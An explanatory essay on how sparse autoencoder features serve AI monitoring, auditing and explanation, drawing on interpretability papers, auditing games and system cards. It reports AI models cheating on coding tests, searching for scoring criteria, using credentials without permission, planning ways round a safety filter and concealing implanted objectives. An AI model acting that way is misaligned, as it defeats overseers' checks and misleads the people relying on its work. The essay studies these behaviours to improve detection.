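People monitoring a known behaviour need a fixed category and a feature, or group of features, that fires on nearly every case, because a second check can remove false alarms but can't recover missed cases. People searching for an unknown problem need surprising detail, and a narrow feature that fires on a few odd cases can start an investigation even if it misses most of the others. People checking an explanation need parts that combine into a short account, so the right level of detail is the one at which a few features cover everything being explained.

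In an invented example, a company has 100,000 transcripts of its model at work, and the model misleads the user in 1,000 of them. A small dictionary has one broad feature for this behaviour. A larger dictionary has five narrow features instead, and no two of them fire on the same transcript.

| What the auditor uses | True cases caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The broad feature | 950 | 9,500 | 9% | 95% |
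| One narrow feature | 150 | 10 | 94% | 15% |
| All five narrow features | 750 | 50 | 94% | 75% |

At two minutes per transcript, an auditor would need about 350 hours to read everything the broad feature flags, and 27 hours to read everything the five narrow features flag. But the narrow features miss a quarter of the cases, and the auditor has to find all five features first. If the auditor has an 80% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding all five is 33% and the average recall is 60%.

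If a language model then rereads the transcripts that the broad feature flagged, keeping 90% of the true cases and discarding 98% of the false alarms, 855 true cases and 190 false alarms remain. Precision is 82% and recall is 86%. For monitoring, the broad feature with this second check catches more cases than the five narrow features, at somewhat lower precision.

The narrow features are better for searching. An auditor who has never thought of this behaviour will see about 15 real cases in 16 transcripts flagged by a narrow feature, compared with one or two in 16 flagged by the broad feature. After noticing the pattern, the auditor can train a probe on the 150 cases, although the probe may learn only the kind of misleading behaviour that this one feature covers.

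### Watching for harmful intent

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a realistic monitoring task, detecting prompts in which a user wants help to do harm. They expected a classifier that uses only a few learned features to work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns in its training data.

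They trained their classifiers on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying. Others included an instruction that made the request innocuous while leaving the harmful words in place. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and innocuous instructions, such as a request to put the text in capitals.

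The researchers compared classifiers that read the model's activity in several forms. Together, the comparisons help to show where an SAE loses performance.

| What the classifier reads | Result | What a shortfall would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts | The model doesn't represent the concept linearly |
| The SAE's copy of the activations | Generally slightly worse | The SAE has discarded information |
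| Between five and 50 learned features | Nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt, worse on unfamiliar ones | A few features can't express the concept reliably |
| The best single feature | Worse than raw activations, though close in some cases | No feature has the right breadth or boundaries |

Poor reconstruction explains only a little of the loss, since a probe on the SAE's reconstruction did almost as well as one on the original activations. Missing features explain some of it. The first SAEs had not been trained on conversations written by the chat model, and further training on such conversations significantly improved the best single feature. Using five or more features then closed most of the remaining gap on familiar prompts, which is consistent with the SAEs having split harmful intent across several features.

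The gap on unfamiliar prompts is harder to explain. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have learned the concept badly, or that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept at all. The second explanation seems plausible because requests for malware, poison and forged documents have little in common except that a safety team wants to stop them. They resemble the categories Barsalou studied, which people form around a goal. If harmful intent is not a basic concept in the model, a perfect dictionary might contain features for malware, poison and forgery but none for harmful intent, and a linear probe would do well by adding many such features together.

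A commenter on the post suggested that the SAE might have found a concept the model really uses, "schmarmful" intent, which agrees with the researchers' definition in most cases. Such a feature would fail the test but might predict the model's behaviour, such as refusals, better than the researchers' category does. Smith and colleagues didn't test this, because they labelled prompts by the user's intent whether or not the model refused.

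### What the failure shows about SAEs

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment doesn't measure how well an SAE decomposes a model. Marks expects that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers become more robust by relying on a few sensible concepts, and Marks saw little reason to expect that they would.

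A DeepMind researcher replied that if SAEs are built for their practical value, they should help with tasks people care about. The researcher would have accepted SAEs performing slightly worse than a probe, but took the size of the gap as a sign that they had not found the right concepts. The team also lost enthusiasm because of other evidence, including failed attempts to remove knowledge from models and known faults such as absorption.

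Marks is right that the result can't show whether the dictionary describes the model well. The result is still a good reason to use a probe when labelled examples are available, because combining several features to represent "harmful intent" requires the same labels as training the probe. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even an ideal SAE should have outperformed the probe.

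The SAE did help the researchers find flaws in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before training the final classifiers, which improved the probe that outperformed the SAE. The researchers add that Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe responded most strongly.

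Larger comparisons from the same year mostly agreed. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review two of them in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that SAE-based classifiers did no better than classifiers on raw activations. This held when labels were scarce, unbalanced or noisy. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE did. One was asking a language model whether the text contained the concept.

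By 2026 the evidence was more mixed. Peng, Movva and colleagues report a growing number of good results for SAEs on known concepts, especially when cost matters. Mallagundla and Patel's topic monitors fit this trend, since they could be smaller when they used SAE features. A probe is still the obvious first choice for a single well-labelled behaviour, but an SAE is more attractive when many monitors can use the same features, because they can share one run of the SAE.

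### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues explain the mixed record of SAEs by whether a task takes a concept as input or produces one as output. They argue that SAEs do poorly when the concept is already chosen, as in detecting mentions of dogs or making a model less sycophantic, but are powerful tools for finding concepts, such as those that predict how many people click on a headline.

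An "unknown" concept in this sense can be familiar. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines attract clicks. The SAE supplies a long list of candidate concepts, and the researcher keeps those that predict the outcome. Movva and colleagues found that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses about headlines and other texts than methods without an SAE, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

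Narrow features are an advantage when looking for unexpected differences between models. Tjuatja and Neubig used an SAE-based method to compare two versions of the language model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Few people would think to test for that, and a broad feature for old documents would have hidden it.

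Gaps in a feature also matter less when searching than when monitoring. If a "surprise" feature misses half of all surprising headlines, the researcher can still read its label, collect surprising headlines by other means and check whether they get more clicks. A monitor with the same gap would miss half of the cases it was meant to catch. Absorption is therefore less harmful in a search, as long as the narrow feature that fires on the missed cases instead has a label someone will notice.

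Splitting a broad feature into narrow ones barely changes an auditor's chance of finding a relevant label by reading at random. In the invented example, suppose the small dictionary has 10,000 features and the large one has 50,000, and the auditor has time to read 1,000 labels. The chance of reading the broad feature's label is 10%. The chance of reading at least one of the five narrow labels is also about 10%, because there are five times as many to find in a list five times as long. Splitting does help when the auditor can sort the list, for example by how much each feature's activity changed during training, because a narrow feature's activity can change a lot where a broad one's would change only slightly.

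Marks describes cases that don't fit neatly into this division, where people know which concept worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model that states what it believes and a model that states what its user believes give the same answer whenever the two beliefs agree, so transcripts alone may not provide training data for a probe. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to cases like this.

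Marks and colleagues demonstrated this method on a classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They looked through its features and removed those related to gender, without using any examples labelled by gender. The method depends heavily on how finely the features divide gender, because a person has to recognise every piece of the concept, and any piece without a clear label stays in. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later proved effective too, which Marks accepts as a sign that the task was easier than it had seemed.

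### Auditing games

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a problem that someone has deliberately put into a model. In the best-known one, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have an objective and conceal it. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

SAE-based methods first looked like the best way to solve this game. Marks later reported that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, also worked well, because it makes a model's training data easier to understand than the researchers had realised. The game is therefore weaker evidence for SAEs, though auditors need access to the training data to use semantic search.

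Games with people are hard to repeat because players who know the answer can't play again, so Anthropic built software agents to take the same challenge (*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*). Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the model not to confess to it, making a version for each combination.

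Their investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each pairing of target and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, then had the target continue each one as ordinary text rather than as chat. SAEs helped little on any type of target. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have.

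SAEs did make a large difference in one case. Some targets were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these targets, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE. Features for AI governance and for criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. These features were useful clues even though they represented the subject and not the behaviour itself. The agent did better still with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in words, succeeding in 14 runs, and with two of the prompting tools, succeeding in 15 runs with each.

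In another case, the features identified the right subject, but the agent couldn't work out the behaviour. The target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers and presenting it as a complete solution. The SAE showed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't check for cheating. A finer-grained feature for input formats wouldn't have helped, because the missing concept was what the model did with the problems.

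Some of these failures have causes other than the features. The agent also misread evidence in plain English, concluding that a model was sycophantic from summaries that described it becoming more and more enthusiastic. The SAE tool was also limited because it showed features from only 50 general prompts. One target gave uncritical feedback only to Anthropic researchers, and a prompt that doesn't mention Anthropic may not activate any feature related to that behaviour, however good the dictionary is.

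The tool also needed heavy filtering. It took the 50 strongest features on each token, asked a language model whether they shared a theme, and discarded the tokens where they didn't. This removes noise, but could also remove combinations that the model uses and people don't recognize. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to make better use of such evidence. They also warn that implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in training.

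### Features in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. Anthropic's system cards from 2025 and 2026 show what SAE features added in real audits, although the company chose which examples to publish.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) used features to study evaluation awareness. The researchers looked for features that became more active during training on honeypots, which are test scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. One responded to "fake or suspicious content". Suppressing it made the model behave worse in simulated audits. In one scenario, the model normally refused to use private data marked "Do Not Use", but with the feature suppressed it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

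Someone searching the dictionary for "being tested" might not have chosen that feature. But a direction the researchers built by contrasting fictional with real scenarios had a similar effect, so the feature helped mainly by suggesting what to investigate. The effects also varied between tests, and on one set of scenarios about financial crime, the rate of misconduct stayed at zero whatever the researchers suppressed.

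The same features would have made a poor monitor. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses to 100 honeypot prompts and used four features, separately and added together, to predict which responses were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention being tested, the predictions were better than chance but weak. So suppressing a feature can change a model's behaviour even if the feature explains little of the difference between good and bad responses.

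In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), features did serve as a monitor. The researchers chose concepts in advance, including deception and unsafe behaviour, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find features that matched them. They then sampled transcripts from the model's training and proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded each feature's highest activation on each transcript.
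2. They flagged a transcript if this activation was in the top 1% of a reference set.
3. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed groups where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason.
4. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

This resembles the broad feature with a second check in the invented example. The third step was necessary because a deception feature may also fire when the model reads about deception or writes a story about a liar. The feature responds to deception as a topic, but overseers care about whether the model itself is being deceptive. Narrowing the feature to a subject such as "financial deception" wouldn't separate the behavior from the topic.

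In one episode the monitor found, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched a file system for the criteria that would determine its score. In another, a feature for guilt fired when the model had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead. Anthropic doesn't report how many such episodes the monitor missed or compare the monitor with a probe for the same concepts, so these examples are evidence that the method finds real cases, but not that it finds most of them.

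Auditors also draw conclusions from inactive features. In one test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), researchers suspected that the model had given a false excuse for refusing a task. They were reassured because features related to concealment, deception and false excuses showed no new activity at that point. The strength of this evidence depends on recall. In the invented example, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is misleading a user, then sees no activity.

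| Features that stayed silent | Chance that the model is misleading the user |
|---|---|
| One narrow feature | 17.5% |
| All five narrow features | 5.9% |
| The broad feature | 1.4% |

When one narrow lying feature doesn't fire, that is little evidence that a model is honest, even though the model is almost always lying when the feature does fire. Checking several features, as Anthropic did, is better, but they could still miss some lies because of absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one. Auditors who want to treat inactive features as evidence of honesty need to measure recall on cases where a model is known to be lying.

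By September 2026, Anthropic had changed its main tool for analyzing model internals. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1*, that analysis relies on natural language autoencoders and reports no SAE features.

### Following an explanation

A good explanation may combine features of very different breadth. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One feature represented a final digit of 5, and another represented problems of roughly 40 plus 50. Neither gives the answer alone, but together they lead to 95. They also point out that precise features can show what a model is planning. If a feature for "rabbit" had fired on all animals, its activity before a line of verse wouldn't have shown that the model had already chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme.

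Splitting can make such accounts much longer. Suppose the true explanation of a response has three steps: the model detects a test, predicts that a grader will reward caution, and refuses. With one feature per step, a reader has two links to check. If the dictionary divides each step into five features, there are 15 features and up to 50 links. Grouping the features can restore the three steps, but then someone has to justify the groups.

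Even a single distinction can involve many features. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, a forum post about the model from the 2025 auditing game, found 43 features whose activity differed between responses that hid the objective and responses that admitted it. The pattern was repeatable, but some of it reflected language habits the model had before it learned to conceal anything. The list is a starting point for an explanation, but it is much too long to be one. It may also include many features that play no part in the decision to conceal, because the author observed the features without changing them.

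There is little evidence on how many features people can follow. Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw output from tools that read activations was too long and noisy even for their software agent. At 50 features per token, a 200-token passage produces 10,000 labels. Neither their study nor the system cards tested how many features a person can keep track of, or whether people reach better conclusions from five broad features than from 20 narrow ones.

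A short list can also mislead if the labels leave something out. In one episode from the Mythos Preview card, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, so the model planned a way round the filter. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violation fired, which looks like evidence of bad intent. But written descriptions of the same activations suggested that the model considered its solution legitimate. An explanation needs to cover both that the model was getting round a check and whether it thought this was wrong, but Anthropic concluded that the features tracked only the first.

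Another feature in that card, labeled "unsafe and risky code", was active while the model searched for login credentials it had no permission to use. Strengthening the feature made the model stop and refuse more often. Weakening it also reduced the searching, because the idea of doing so no longer came up. Anthropic thinks such features represent both an action and a negative attitude to it. A person would normally treat these as two concepts, and an auditor who knew only the label would wrongly predict that strengthening the feature would increase the searching.

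Mixed directions could cause a similar problem in the Sonnet 4.5 study. If a suppressed feature combined awareness of testing with a tendency to behave ethically, suppressing it would have made the model behave worse even if awareness of testing had no effect. Anthropic couldn't rule this out, but considered it unlikely because neither the texts that most strongly activated the features nor the contrasting prompts concerned good or bad behaviour.

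Splitting produces the opposite error. If switching off one of the five narrow features described earlier stops the model from misleading users in the 15% of cases where that feature fires, an auditor who tries this on ten random cases has a 20% chance of seeing no change, and might conclude that the concept doesn't matter. Switching off the broad feature would stop the model from misleading users in about nine of the ten cases.

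When such a test fails, an auditor can check whether the features' level of detail caused the failure. The auditor first replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them. If the behaviour disappears, the SAE has probably lost information the behaviour depends on, and regrouping features won't restore it. If the behaviour remains, the auditor can switch off larger and larger groups of related features. If switching off a group works where switching off single features didn't, this suggests the concept was split across several features. If only very large groups work, the dictionary may have no feature for the concept, or the explanation may be wrong.

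Features may be the wrong tool for some questions. Anthropic tried to explain why certain kinds of misconduct became more common during Mythos Preview's training. It had difficulty tracing the changes to particular features, whose effects often changed during training. Searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the behaviour sometimes worked better, because it found examples that had directly rewarded the misconduct.
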